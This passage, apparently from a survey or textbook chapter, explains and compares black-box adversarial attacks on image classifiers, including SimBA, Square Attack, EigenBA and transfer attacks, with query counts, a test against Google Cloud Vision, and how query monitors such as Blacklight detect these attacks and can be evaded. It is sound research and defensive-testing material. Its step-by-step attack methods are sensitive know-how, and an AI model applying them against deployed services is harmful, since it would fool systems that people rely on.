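At r = 1/8, the attack still succeeds on every image, though with 2.5 times the mean squared change. At r = 1/32, it fails on almost half of them even though it uses the gradient. The best fraction also varies between images, so SimBA-DCT starts with the lowest 1/8 of the frequencies and adds another 1/32 whenever it has tried them all. If these fractions apply to each axis, as in the 2018 paper, the first extension increases the number of directions from 2,352 to 3,675.

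Any orthonormal basis would work in principle, but keeping random directions orthogonal takes a lot of computation and memory. The standard procedure, Gram–Schmidt, compares each new direction with all earlier ones, so it must store them all. For an ImageNet image, 10,000 directions would take about 6 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers. Later attacks use a surrogate model instead. *Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback* (2020) uses one to select promising pixels, and *Adversarial Eigen Attack on Black-Box Models* (2020) computes the directions from the surrogate's derivatives.

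### ImageNet results

Guo and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 using 1,000 ImageNet validation images it classified correctly. They set η = 0.2 and allowed at most 10,000 steps for untargeted attacks and 30,000 for targeted ones, with a random target class for each image. Discarded directions count as steps and take two queries each, so the attacks could use up to 20,000 and 60,000 queries. By the norm formula, the perturbation could reach an L2 norm of 20 or 34.6, but most runs stopped long before that.

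They compared SimBA with six other black-box attacks. Three use only the predicted label:

- The boundary attack, by Brendel and colleagues, starts from a heavily perturbed image that the network already misclassifies and moves it towards the clean image.
- The low-frequency boundary attack (LFBA) restricts the boundary attack's random moves to low DCT frequencies.
- Opt-attack searches for the direction in which the decision boundary is closest.

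The other three use scores to estimate a gradient, as Bhambri and colleagues explain in their survey:

- QL-attack averages the scores of many noisy copies of the image and uses the resulting estimate in PGD.
- Bandits-TD saves queries by reusing its previous estimate and by assuming that neighbouring pixels have similar gradients.
- AutoZOOM estimates the gradient in a space with fewer dimensions and enlarges the result to the size of the image.

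The table gives each attack's success rate, average number of queries and average L2 norm (0–1 scale).

| Attack | Untargeted success (%) | Queries | L2 | Targeted success (%) | Queries | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary attack | 100 | 123,407 | 5.98 | – | – | – |
| Opt-attack | 100 | 71,100 | 6.98 | – | – | – |
| LFBA | 100 | 30,000 | 6.34 | – | – | – |
| QL-attack | 85.4 | 28,174 | 8.27 | 98.7 | 20,614 | 11.39 |
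| Bandits-TD | 80.5 | 5,251 | 5.00 | – | – | – |
| AutoZOOM | – | – | – | 100 | 13,525 | 26.74 |
| SimBA | 98.6 | 1,665 | 3.98 | 100 | 7,899 | 9.53 |
| SimBA-DCT | 97.8 | 1,283 | 3.06 | 96.5 | 8,824 | 7.04 |

In untargeted attacks, both versions of SimBA used fewer queries and smaller perturbations than any of the other attacks. At Google's price, 1,665 queries would cost about $2.50. For SimBA-DCT, Guo and colleagues give 1,283 queries in their table but 1,232 in the text, a difference too small to affect any comparison.

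The number of queries varied widely between images. Half of the untargeted SimBA runs needed no more than 944 queries, and half of the SimBA-DCT runs needed no more than 582. One SimBA-DCT run needed only 36. A minority of difficult images raised the averages.

Because of this spread, SimBA-DCT has the lower median in targeted attacks (4,854 queries against 7,038) but the higher average. It also failed on some images, about 2.5% according to the text and 3.5% according to the table, while SimBA succeeded on every image. A run of 4,854 queries tries at least 2,427 directions, because each direction takes at most two queries. If SimBA-DCT starts with 2,352 directions, then at least half of its targeted runs tried all the initial low-frequency directions and moved on to higher frequencies.

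DenseNet-121 was about as vulnerable as ResNet-50. Almost every untargeted attack on it succeeded within 6,000 queries with SimBA and 4,000 with SimBA-DCT. Inception v3 was harder to fool, and some images took more than 10,000 queries.

### How fair are the baselines?

SimBA's lead over some of the other attacks is less certain than it appears in the table. A label-only attack such as LFBA starts with a misclassified image and uses queries to shrink the perturbation, so its query count depends on when the attacker stops. The 30,000 in the table equals the query limit that Guo, Frank and Weinberger had used for LFBA a year earlier. In their paper, LFBA needed only 2,926 queries on average to reach an L2 norm of 6.98. SimBA still needs fewer queries and ends with a smaller perturbation, but it uses the network's probabilities, which LFBA does not.

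For Bandits-TD, Guo and colleagues ran the attack themselves with its default settings and got 5,251 queries and 80.5% success. A survey by Bhambri and colleagues lists much better results from the attack's developers, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry. On a ResNet-50 with an L2 budget and a limit of 10,000 queries, the attack averaged 993 queries and succeeded on 90.3% of images. The survey is not fully reliable here, since it lists these results under targeted attacks but describes them as untargeted in the text, and it gives SimBA's target network as Inception v3 instead of ResNet-50.

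If the figure of 993 queries is right, Bandits-TD used fewer queries than SimBA but failed more often. An attack can average fewer queries just because it gives up on difficult images, so the two figures don't show which attack is more efficient. The claim that SimBA needs three to four times fewer queries than Bandits-TD depends on the weaker re-run.

The AutoZOOM comparison has a different problem. Guo and colleagues took AutoZOOM's results from its original paper, which attacked Inception v3, and found in their own tests that this network was harder to fool than ResNet-50. That could explain some of AutoZOOM's extra queries, but it less easily explains why its L2 norm was almost three times SimBA's.

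### From perturbation size to accepted steps

Because the norm is η√k before clipping, the average L2 norm gives a rough estimate of how many steps SimBA kept. For the untargeted attack, the estimate is (3.98/0.2)² ≈ 396 steps. At 1.5 queries each, these steps account for only 594 of the 1,665 queries used in an average run.

Discarded directions account for some of the rest. If SimBA keeps 73% of the directions it draws, it discards about 146 directions in the course of 396 accepted steps, and each discarded direction uses two queries. This raises the total to 887, which is close to the median of 944 but only about half the average.

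The spread between runs probably explains much of the remaining gap. Suppose one run keeps 100 steps and another keeps 900. Their norms are 2 and 6, and the average norm of 4 would correspond to 400 steps, but the true average is 500. The more uneven the runs are, the more this calculation underestimates the number of steps. Clipping also leads to an underestimate, because a pixel value near the end of its range moves by less than η.

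The same calculation for SimBA-DCT gives 234 accepted steps and, if 98% of directions are useful, about 361 queries, well below even the median of 582. SimBA-DCT therefore probably discards many more than 2% of directions over a whole run, possibly because low-frequency directions help less often once the attack has changed the image.

### CIFAR-10

Guo and colleagues ran targeted attacks against another ResNet-50 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images without adjusting any settings. Both versions of SimBA succeeded on every image within 10,000 queries.

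| Attack | Average queries | Median queries | Average L2 (0–1 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 322 | 297 | 2.04 |
| SimBA-DCT | 353 | 312 | 2.21 |

The medians are close to the averages, so few images were very difficult. AutoZOOM needed slightly fewer queries, 259 on average, but its perturbations were larger, with an average L2 norm of 3.53.

Low frequencies gave no advantage here, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the smaller images. At this size, SimBA-DCT would start with only 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 directions, since one eighth of 32 is 4. An L2 norm of 2.21 takes about 122 accepted steps, so a typical run would have to extend its basis several times, beyond the lowest frequencies.

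### Google Cloud Vision

Guo and colleagues also tested SimBA on Google Cloud Vision. The service returned scores for only the most likely concepts, not a probability for every class, so they counted an attack as successful if it removed the original top three concepts from the list. At each step, SimBA tried to lower the highest score among those three. In one example, the service's top label for an image of camera equipment was "Camera Accessory" at 87% before the attack. Afterwards, it labeled the image "Weapon" and "Gun" at 94%.

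SimBA succeeded on 70% of 50 random images within 5,000 calls, which would cost at most $7.50 per image. LFBA succeeded on 25% within the same limit. An LFBA run counted as a success if its L2 norm was no larger than the largest in any successful SimBA run, which is a fairly generous condition. With only 50 images, the margin of error on the 70% is about 13 percentage points, but the gap between the two attacks is much larger.

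## SimBA among other query attacks, and defences against them

SimBA tests one small change at a time and immediately keeps or discards it. An attacker can instead use a batch of queries around a single image to estimate the gradient there, then take an ordinary PGD step. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) uses this method, which Guo and colleagues list as QL-attack in their comparison.

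### Estimating the gradient from random probes

The attacker draws a random direction u, for example with independent entries of mean 0 and variance 1, and queries two points a small distance σ along it on either side of the image. If g is the gradient of the loss, then

[L(x + σu, y) − L(x − σu, y)] / 2σ ≈ g · u

This is the slope of the loss along u. The attacker multiplies u by its slope, does the same for m random directions and averages the results. The expected value of the average is g, because u_i² averages 1 and the product of two different entries averages 0.

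On the toy loss L(a, b) = a + 0.5b − 3ab, two probes from (0, 0) happen to be enough to recover the gradient exactly. The slope along (1, 1) is 1.5, which contributes (1.5, 1.5). The slope along (1, −1) is 0.5, which contributes (0.5, −0.5). The average of these two vectors is the gradient, (1, 0.5). PGD can then use the estimate in place of the gradient, with the same budget, step size and projection.

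An attacker can probe far fewer directions than a real image has values. With m random directions and n values, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is roughly √(m/(m + n)). For an ImageNet image with 150,528 values, 50 directions take 100 queries and give a cosine of about 0.018, so the estimate is almost perpendicular to the true gradient. Steps along the estimate still raise the loss on average, but slowly.

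*Adversarial Eigen Attack on Black-Box Models* explains that SimBA needs fewer queries because it uses only the sign of each slope and ignores its size. The change SimBA tests to find the sign also becomes part of the attack if it lowers the true class's probability, whereas a probe used to estimate a gradient only provides information.

### Square Attack

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, kept SimBA's principle of testing a random change and accepting it if it helps, but used much larger changes. Their attack, which later became one of the four in AutoAttack, works within a fixed budget ε. The L∞ version goes as follows:

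1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, change each colour channel by +ε or −ε at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position. Its size follows a fixed schedule that starts large and shrinks.
3. For each colour channel, set the perturbation inside the square to +ε or −ε at random, and clip the result to the valid pixel range.
4. Query the new image. Keep the change if it lowers the true class's score minus the highest other score.
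5. Stop if the label is wrong. Otherwise return to step 2.

In the ImageNet experiments, the first squares cover 5% of a 224 × 224 image, or about 50 × 50 pixels. The attack halves this share eight times over 10,000 queries, which brings the squares down to 3 × 3 pixels. Each proposal takes one query, while SimBA may take two to test a direction.

Square Attack can also revise earlier choices. Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute SimBA's inefficiency to its small steps and to its orthogonal directions, which prevent later steps from undoing a bad one. With the toy loss, if SimBA changes b first, with η = 1, it ends at (−1, 1) with a loss of 2.5 and no directions left. If a and b are two colour values of the same pixel and Square Attack changes a one-pixel square, it draws one of the four corners at random on every query, so it always has a one in four chance of moving to (1, −1), where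 the loss is 3.5.

The square shape suits convolutional networks because their filters read small square patches, and a square fills as many of those patches as possible for a given number of changed pixels. With 36 pixels, a 6 × 6 square contains 16 positions of a 3 × 3 filter, a 4 × 9 rectangle contains 14, and scattered pixels may contain none. In a test on an ordinary ResNet-50 at an L∞ budget of ε = 0.05 (0–1 scale), the attack took an average of 401 queries using scattered pixels with independent signs, 153 using squares with independent signs, and 73 using squares with one sign per colour channel. Replacing the stripes with a random start raised this last average to 91.

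Under an L2 budget, the attack erases the perturbation in one square and uses the freed length to strengthen the perturbation in another, which keeps the total L2 norm at ε. For example, if the two squares hold perturbations of length 0.3 and 0.4 in one colour channel, the strengthened perturbation can have length 0.5, since 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.5².

### SimBA and Square Attack with the same L2 budget

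Andriushchenko and colleagues compared the two attacks on 1,000 ImageNet validation images, using an L2 budget of ε = 5 (0–1 scale) and at most 10,000 queries per image. They also included Bandits-TD, one of the baselines in Guo and colleagues' paper. All attacks were untargeted, and the query counts cover only successful runs.

| Network | Attack | Failed (%) | Average queries | Median queries |
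|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Bandits-TD | 9.8 | 1,486 | 660 |
| Inception v3 | SimBA-DCT | 35.5 | 651 | 564 |
| Inception v3 | Square Attack | 7.1 | 1,100 | 385 |
| ResNet-50 | Bandits-TD | 6.8 | 939 | 392 |
| ResNet-50 | SimBA-DCT | 12.7 | 582 | 467 |
| ResNet-50 | Square Attack | 0.7 | 616 | 170 |
| VGG-16 | Bandits-TD | 10.2 | 511 | 196 |
| VGG-16 | SimBA-DCT | 7.9 | 452 | 360 |
| VGG-16 | Square Attack | 0.8 | 377 | 109 |

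SimBA-DCT's average query counts on the first two networks are misleadingly low because they exclude the difficult images on which it failed. On images where all three attacks succeeded, SimBA-DCT averaged 647, 563 and 421 queries on the three networks, compared with 352, 287 and 217 for Square Attack. SimBA-DCT's averages were thus almost twice Square Attack's, and its medians were three to four times as high.

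SimBA's failure rate depends partly on how the experiment applied the perturbation budget. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran SimBA with mostly default settings and counted a run as successful only if its final perturbation was within ε = 5. Checking the final perturbation is fair to a given run, since the perturbation only grows as SimBA adds steps. But the successful runs used only a small part of the 10,000 queries allowed. Based on the scaling in the previous section, halving η should reduce a final norm of 7 to about 4.95 and take about twice as many queries. A smaller η would probably have turned some of these failures into successes and widened the gap in queries.

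The Bandits-TD results also help settle the doubt about SimBA's original comparison, in which Bandits-TD did much worse than its developers had reported. Andriushchenko and colleagues found a bug in the published Bandits-TD code, which chose the images to attack without first standardising their pixel values. After they fixed it, Bandits-TD did slightly better than originally reported. On ResNet-50, it then needed 1.6 times as many queries on average as SimBA-DCT, instead of the three to four times that Guo and colleagues claimed, and SimBA-DCT failed almost twice as often.

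### A network that hides its gradients

SimBA doesn't use gradients, but it can still fail where PGD does. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, trained against L∞ attacks, masks its gradients under an L2 budget. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked this network, allowing each black-box method 10,000 queries per image. The table gives the percentage of images still classified correctly at three L2 budgets (0–1 pixel scale).

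| Attack | ε = 2.0 | ε = 2.5 | ε = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1 random start | 79.6 | 69.2 | 57.6 |
| PGD, 100 random starts | 59.8 | 36.0 | 12.7 |
| SimBA | 87.6 | 75.8 | 58.1 |
| Bandits-TD | 80.1 | 32.4 | 12.5 |
| Square Attack | 16.7 | 2.4 | 0.6 |

SimBA does no better than a single run of PGD at any budget. This time Andriushchenko and colleagues searched for good settings instead of using the defaults, and chose single-pixel steps of 0.5. Steps that large can push a black pixel past the thresholds in the network's first layer, but only 16 of them fit within ε = 2 and 36 within ε = 3. SimBA also runs out of directions to try. An MNIST image has 784 values, so trying both signs of each takes at most 1,568 queries, and the rest of the query allowance goes unused.

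PGD did much better here than in Mądry and colleagues' test, where it found no adversarial examples even at ε = 4.5. The two implementations must differ in their starting points or other settings, so PGD's results on a network like this are weak evidence of how robust the network is.

Square Attack can compete with gradient attacks on the same network under the original L∞ budget of 0.3 (0–1 scale). It left 88.25% accuracy, compared with 88.13% for the best known white-box attack and 89.3% for the strongest PGD run in Mądry and colleagues' paper. That result took 50 runs of up to 20,000 queries each, or a million queries for every image the network still classified correctly. An outside attacker could hardly make that many queries, but a network's owner could use this method to test the network.

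### Choosing SimBA's directions with a surrogate

An attacker who has a similar network, called a surrogate, can use it to choose directions that are more likely to work than random ones. *Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback* presents three attacks based on this idea. In SimBA+, the attacker computes the surrogate's gradient and picks each pixel with probability proportional to the gradient's absolute value there. The attacker then spreads each change over neighbouring pixels in a bell-shaped pattern and tests it as SimBA does.

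SimBA++ alternates these steps with gradient steps computed on the surrogate alone. After each surrogate step, the attacker queries the target and keeps the new image only if the target's loss has moved in the right direction. A misleading surrogate step therefore wastes one query, but the attacker discards the resulting image. The third attack, LeBA, also trains the surrogate on the target's responses, so that its gradients become more useful as the attack goes on. SimBA's exact norm formula doesn't hold for any of the three, because smoothed changes to neighbouring pixels overlap and are not orthogonal, so the attacker must control the size of the perturbation by clipping.

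EigenBA, from the *Adversarial Eigen Attack* paper, uses a surrogate without training it further. It assumes that the target relies on much the same image features as one of the surrogate's inner layers. Let h(x) be the output of that layer, a list of m numbers, and let J be the Jacobian, the m × n table of derivatives that shows how each of those numbers changes with each pixel value. One round goes as follows:

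1. Compute J at the current image.
2. Find the unit direction q that makes Jq longest, then the one that does so among directions at right angles to the first, and continue until there are K directions.
3. Try each direction on the target as SimBA would, with the minus sign first.
4. If the label is still correct, start again from the new image.

The directions in the second step are the right singular vectors of J with the largest singular values, which standard software can compute. The paper proves that if the attacker knows nothing about how the target uses the m features, these K directions give the largest expected change in the target's output for a given L2 norm.

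The experiments used 1,000 images per setting and allowed 10,000 queries on ImageNet and 2,000 on CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, the surrogate was a ResNet-18 and the target a ResNet-50. For CIFAR-10, both were ResNet-18s, but the surrogate was trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with different classes. The query averages include failed runs, while the L2 norms (0–1 scale) cover only successful ones.

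| Target and goal | SimBA-DCT success (%) | Queries | L2 | EigenBA success (%) | Queries | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, untargeted | 98.8 | 1,056 | 3.08 | 98.6 | 518 | 3.62 |
| ImageNet, targeted | 81.3 | 5,437 | 6.61 | 80.6 | 4,140 | 7.93 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 99.8 | 440 | 0.575 | 99.8 | 99 | 0.472 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 95.3 | 830 | 0.777 | 99.8 | 244 | 0.692 |

On CIFAR-10, EigenBA saves 71–78% of the queries and also makes smaller perturbations. The ImageNet savings are less clear, because EigenBA's perturbations are larger there and query counts are hard to compare when the norms differ. If the fall in probability is proportional to η, SimBA's query count is inversely proportional to the square of its final norm. SimBA-DCT could then have matched EigenBA's norm of 3.62 with about 765 queries in the untargeted attack, so EigenBA's saving is closer to a third than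 a half. In the targeted attack, the same correction lowers SimBA-DCT's count to about 3,780 queries, which would remove EigenBA's advantage. Both corrected counts are rough estimates.

In the same experiment, the single-pixel version of SimBA averaged 1,519 queries at an L2 norm of 3.96, close to the 1,665 queries and norm of 3.98 that Guo and colleagues originally reported for ImageNet.

The surrogate doesn't have to be very accurate. In one test, it was a copy of the CIFAR-10 target model with a random share of its weights set to zero. With 70% of the weights left, a new classifier trained on the surrogate's features reached only 69% accuracy, but EigenBA needed 195 queries, compared with 440 for SimBA-DCT. With 60% left, EigenBA needed 382 queries and a much larger perturbation, so the surrogate was probably no longer worth using. With 50% left, EigenBA needed 700 queries and failed on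 8% of images.

A simpler use of surrogates may work even better. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks, compared three attacks with the same four surrogate networks available to each. Square Attack, which doesn't use surrogates, averaged 2,317 queries. ODS-RGF, which uses them to choose directions for gradient estimation, averaged 1,242 and succeeded on 97.7% of images. Hybrid-Square first makes adversarial examples on the surrogates, submits them to the target, and runs Square Attack only on those that fail. It succeeded on every image and averaged 117 queries, which suggests that most images needed only the first submission.

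### Where SimBA ranks in later surveys

Suya and colleagues call SimBA and Square Attack the state of the art among attacks that use all the output scores and no surrogate model. They based this judgement on the literature and did not run SimBA themselves. Andriushchenko and colleagues' measurements support that judgement much better for Square Attack than for SimBA.

*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) tested 29 query attacks in a common codebase, on CIFAR-10 and on 1,000 ImageNet images, one from each class. Most attacks were run under both L2 and L∞ budgets. In its tests, Square Attack performed best in the random-search category, which includes SimBA. The best overall were MCG and PRGF, which both combine queries with information from surrogate models. Before 2022, most new score-based attacks improved either the success rate or the number of queries, but not both.

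Zheng and colleagues also found that images far from the network's decision boundary needed more queries, whichever attack they used. Two more recent architectures, ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16, resisted query attacks better than ResNet-50 and VGG-19. SimBA's original tests used older networks, so the published query counts may underestimate how many queries it needs on newer ones.

SimBA's lead is smaller in these comparisons than in its original paper. It still needs fewer queries on average than Bandits-TD at the same L2 budget, but it usually fails more often. Square Attack needs fewer queries than SimBA and fails less often when both are tested on the same images. SimBA's remaining strengths are its simplicity and an exact formula for the size of the perturbation.

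### What happens when the target returns less

An untargeted SimBA attack needs only the model's probability for the true class. That class remains the top label until the attack succeeds, so a service that returns only the top label and its probability provides enough information. A targeted attack is harder because the target class may not be among the returned scores. An attacker can avoid this problem by starting from an image of the target class and gradually moving it towards the original image while keeping the target class among the returned scores.

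Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack in this way. With only the top score available, it did better than a similar version of Ilyas and colleagues' attack, but mostly worse than SignFlip, which uses only the label. Attacks evidently do not yet use partial scores well. The best attack using only labels succeeded on about 20% of targeted attempts within 10,000 queries, while attacks using all scores succeeded on nearly all of them.

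SimBA cannot work from labels alone. The label stays the same until the attack succeeds, so almost every step appears to have no effect and SimBA discards it.

Rounded scores also make SimBA discard useful steps. By the estimate in the previous section, an average untargeted run on ImageNet keeps about 396 steps. The true class's probability can fall by at most 1 over the whole run, so an average step lowers it by 0.0025 or less. If the service rounds to two decimal places, a step that small changes the reported value at most about a quarter of the time. Rounding never makes SimBA keep a harmful step, and the attacker can respond with a larger η, though this makes the perturbation more visible.

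Random noise in the scores can make the attacker accept bad steps and reject good ones. If the service adds independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each reported probability, the difference between two readings has a standard deviation of about 0.014. A step that truly lowers the probability by 0.0025 then appears to lower it only 57% of the time. To be right 95% of the time, the attacker would have to average about 87 readings of each image. Averaging works only if the service draws new noise for each query. If the noise depends only on the image, repeating a query returns the same value.

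SimBA makes the problem worse by comparing each new reading with the one recorded at the last accepted step. It keeps a step when the reading is low, so the recorded value is often low partly by chance. If a reading comes out 0.02 below the true probability, SimBA then rejects most useful steps until another reading has a similarly low error. Querying the current image again before each comparison would remove this bias but would add queries. Gradient estimation is less affected because it averages many probes, so their errors partly cancel.

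Noise this small rarely changes the top-ranked class, and a service can choose the label before adding it, so it affects ordinary users little. Services whose customers need precise probabilities can add less of it.

### Watching for near-duplicate queries

A service can also look for signs of an attack in the sequence of queries. SimBA's queries are nearly identical. With single-pixel directions, two consecutive queries differ in at most two of the 150,528 values in an ImageNet image, and with η = 0.2 their L2 distance is at most 0.4. Two unrelated photographs whose values typically differ by 0.3 on a 0–1 scale are about 116 apart, so it is easy to set a threshold that separates the two cases.

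Comparing every new image with all earlier ones would take too much computation, so Blacklight, a defence of this kind, stores a compact fingerprint of each query. It rounds the pixel values coarsely to remove small changes, then computes hashes of many short stretches of the image and keeps a selection of the hashes. A hash is a short code that changes completely if its input changes at all. A one-pixel change affects only the few stretches that contain that pixel, so consecutive SimBA queries share most of their hashes. If a new query shares enough hashes with an earlier one, the service can reject it or block the account.

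SimBA-DCT's steps change every value in a colour channel, but by too little to avoid detection. If the service rounds to multiples of 50, at most about 1% of the values in that channel round differently from one accepted step to the next. Gradient estimation has the same weakness because its probes are all close to one image. Square Attack's first squares cover 5% of the pixels, but the later ones cover only a few.

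Suya and colleagues treat the risk of detection as a drawback of each query, along with its price. This favours attacks such as Hybrid-Square, which may submit only one image and so produce no near-duplicates. Attackers who know how a near-duplicate monitor works have made it less effective by changing their queries so that they no longer match.

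## Transfer: do the adversarial examples fool other models?

Adversarial examples made by running a gradient attack on a surrogate network also fool the target when the two networks make the same mistakes. Networks trained on the same task with similar data often do, but how often depends heavily on the attack used.

### Four Inception networks

Kurakin and colleagues measured transfer between the four ImageNet networks they had attacked directly. Networks A and B are the two copies of Inception v3, C is the version with a different activation function, and D is Inception v4. They ran the 1,000 images perturbed on each network at ε = 16 (0–255 scale) through the other three. The table gives two measures, in percent, for examples made on A.

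| Attack | Transfer rate to B | to C | to D | Error rate on A | on B | on C | on D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 56 | 58 | 47 | 65 | 52 | 53 | 45 |
| iFGSM | 46 | 45 | 33 | 78 | 51 | 50 | 42 |
| Iterative least likely class | 13 | 13 | 9 | 100 | 32 | 31 | 27 |

FGSM's transfer rate is 10 to 14 points higher than iFGSM's, but their error rates are within three points of each other on every target.

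The two measures have different denominators. The transfer rate is the share of images the target gets wrong among those that A classified correctly before the attack and wrongly afterwards. The error rate counts all 1,000 images, whether or not the attack worked on A.

By a rough calculation, iFGSM produces slightly more examples that fool both A and B than FGSM does, although a smaller share of its examples that fool A also fool B. Inception v3 misclassifies about 22% of clean images. FGSM raises A's error rate to 65%, so it newly fools A on about 43% of images, and 56% of those also fool B, or about 24% of all images. iFGSM newly fools A on about 56% of images, and 46% of those also fool B, or about 26% of all images.

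The rest of the error rate consists mainly of images that B would have misclassified anyway. This matters most for the least-likely-class attack, whose 32% error rate on B is only about 10 points above B's error rate on clean images.

The right measure depends on the attacker. Kurakin and colleagues note that the transfer rate applies to an attacker who tests each example on the surrogate first and submits only those that work there. If each submission is costly or risky, FGSM is the better of the two attacks. The error rate applies to an attacker who alters every available image to cause as many mistakes as possible, and the two attacks do this almost equally well when A is the surrogate.

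However, the near-tie does not hold in general. Averaged over all twelve pairs of different networks, FGSM leads by 15 points in transfer rate (54% to 39%) and by 5 points in error rate (51% to 46%). The near-tie also disappears under the stricter top-5 measure. On B, the top-5 error is 28% for FGSM and 17% for iFGSM, even though iFGSM does far more damage on A itself (76% against 46%). When an iFGSM example fools another network, that network usually still ranks the true class near the top.

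A larger budget helps every attack transfer. When Kurakin and colleagues doubled ε from 8 to 16, the number of examples that fooled the surrogate rose by less than 1%, but the number that also fooled the target rose by more than 20%.

### Where PGD transfers better than FGSM

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues found the opposite order in most cases. They made examples at ε = 8 (0–255 scale) on one network and tested them on an independently trained one. PGD ran for 7 steps. The table gives the percentage of images that the target still classifies correctly, so lower figures mean better transfer.

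| Surrogate | Target | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, ordinary | Simple, ordinary | 92.7 | 32.9 | 6.6 |
| Wide, ordinary | Wide, ordinary | 95.2 | 21.3 | 0.0 |
| Wide, PGD-trained | Wide, PGD-trained | 87.3 | 67.0 | 64.2 |
| Wide, ordinary | Wide, PGD-trained | 87.3 | 85.6 | 86.0 |
| Wide, PGD-trained | Wide, ordinary | 95.2 | 80.6 | 79.7 |
| Wide, ordinary | Wide, FGSM-trained | 90.3 | 53.7 | 56.5 |

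These figures are absolute accuracies, which favour the attack that fools the surrogate more often. This probably explains PGD's lead on the two PGD-trained networks. A direct FGSM attack on such a network lowers its accuracy by 31.2 points, and the transferred version lowers it by 20.3, which is 65% as much. For 7-step PGD, the drops are 37.3 and 23.1 points, or 62%. Transferred PGD therefore lowers the target's accuracy more than transferred FGSM does, but retains slightly less of its white-box effect. These percentages only approximate the transfer rate, because they don't track individual images.

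Dividing by the direct attack's damage cannot explain the result for the simple ordinary networks. On these networks, the transferred attack does 92% as much damage as the direct one for FGSM and 94% for PGD, so PGD does at least as well as FGSM on both measures. Unlike the ImageNet test, this one uses the same architecture for the surrogate and the target, ten classes instead of a thousand, a random starting point, and steps of a quarter of the budget instead of a sixteenth. The experiments do not separate the effects of these differences. On MNIST, at ε = 0.3 (0–1 scale), 40-step PGD also transferred better than FGSM between two ordinary copies of the same network, leaving 26.0% accuracy compared with 41.9% for FGSM.

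The 0.0% in the second row calls for some caution because a direct 7-step attack on a wide ordinary network leaves 4.1% accuracy, and an attack made on another network would not normally reduce accuracy further. The transfer tests may have used slightly different settings.

The choice of surrogate matters much more than the choice between FGSM and PGD. Against a PGD-trained target, examples from an ordinary network lower accuracy by less than 2 points, while examples from another PGD-trained network lower it by more than 20. Examples made on a PGD-trained network also have little effect on an ordinary one. An attacker who doesn't know how the target was trained can easily pick a poor surrogate.

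Whether PGD or FGSM transfers better may also depend on the surrogate's architecture. Mądry and colleagues attacked their PGD-trained MNIST network with adversarial examples made on a second copy of it. PGD reduced the network's accuracy to 96.0% and FGSM to 96.8%. When the surrogate had a different architecture, FGSM was the stronger attack, reducing accuracy to 95.4% compared with 96.4% for PGD.

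Transfer attacks can help test defences. In the last row of the table, the FGSM-trained network keeps 95.1% accuracy against FGSM examples made with its own gradients, but only 53.7% against those made with an ordinary network's gradients. An attacker with access to the defended network's gradients should do better, so a transfer attack that beats the same attack run directly is evidence of gradient masking.

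### The overfitting account and the photograph test

Iterative attacks can be stronger than FGSM against the surrogate but weaker against other networks. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that this happens because iterative attacks overfit to the surrogate's particular weights, but they did not study it further. Dong and colleagues developed the idea by comparing an attack to training. Just as a model can learn accidental features of its training data and then do badly on new data, an iterative attack can find a peak in the loss that exists only in the surrogate. FGSM takes one step along a gradient that other networks partly share, so it cannot follow such fine detail.

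If this explanation is right, iterative examples should be fragile in other ways too. Kurakin and colleagues had already tested whether adversarial images still work after being photographed. They printed clean and adversarial images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone, cropped the photographs automatically and passed them to the same Inception v3 network. They took the photographs by hand, so the lighting and camera angle varied a little.

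They measured the destruction rate, which is the share of successful adversarial examples that the network classifies correctly again after they are printed and photographed. In the average case, they chose 102 images at random for each attack. In the prefiltered case, they used only images whose adversarial versions the network misclassified with at least 80% confidence. The table gives top-1 results in percent at ε = 16 (0–255 scale).

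| Attack | Accuracy on digital files | Accuracy on photographs | Undone, average case | Undone, prefiltered case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3 | 36.4 | 12.5 | 5.1 |
| iFGSM | 28.4 | 49.0 | 40.4 | 60.0 |
| Iterative least likely class | 1.0 | 60.0 | 72.2 | 87.5 |

The attack that works best on the digital files works worst on the photographs. The average-case destruction rates for FGSM and iFGSM come from only about 50 successful examples, but the gap between 12.5% for FGSM and 40.4% for iFGSM is too wide to attribute to chance. At ε = 2 the gap is much smaller (61.1% and 71.7%) because the photo process undid most examples from both attacks.

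Prefiltering for confident mistakes lowers the destruction rate for FGSM, as one would expect, but raises it from 40.4% to 60.0% for iFGSM. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that iterative attacks often reach high confidence through subtle adjustments between pixels, which are lost when the image is photographed. In separate tests on digital images, blurring, noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80–90% of iterative examples, while changes in brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of FGSM and iFGSM examples.

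The photograph test supports the overfitting account only indirectly, because it changes the input to one network, while transfer means giving the same input to a different network. A simpler explanation is that FGSM perturbations are longer in L2, which Dong and colleagues allow may help transfer. Under the same L∞ budget, FGSM moves nearly every pixel value by the full ε, but iFGSM moves many of them less, since a value that goes up for eight of ten steps and down for two ends at 60% of the full distance.

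### Momentum

Dong and colleagues changed iFGSM so that each step follows an accumulated gradient instead of the current one. Their momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM) starts with m_0 = 0 and repeats

m_{N+1} = μ · m_N + ∇L(x_N, y) / ‖∇L(x_N, y)‖₁

x_{N+1} = x_N + α · sign(m_{N+1})

Dividing by the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of all the derivatives, gives every gradient the same weight in the sum, whatever its size. The decay factor μ sets how much of the previous sum the attack keeps at each step. With μ = 0 this is iFGSM, and with μ = 1 the attack follows the plain sum of all normalised gradients so far. Transfer was best at around μ = 1. The formula needs no clipping to the budget because α = ε/T.

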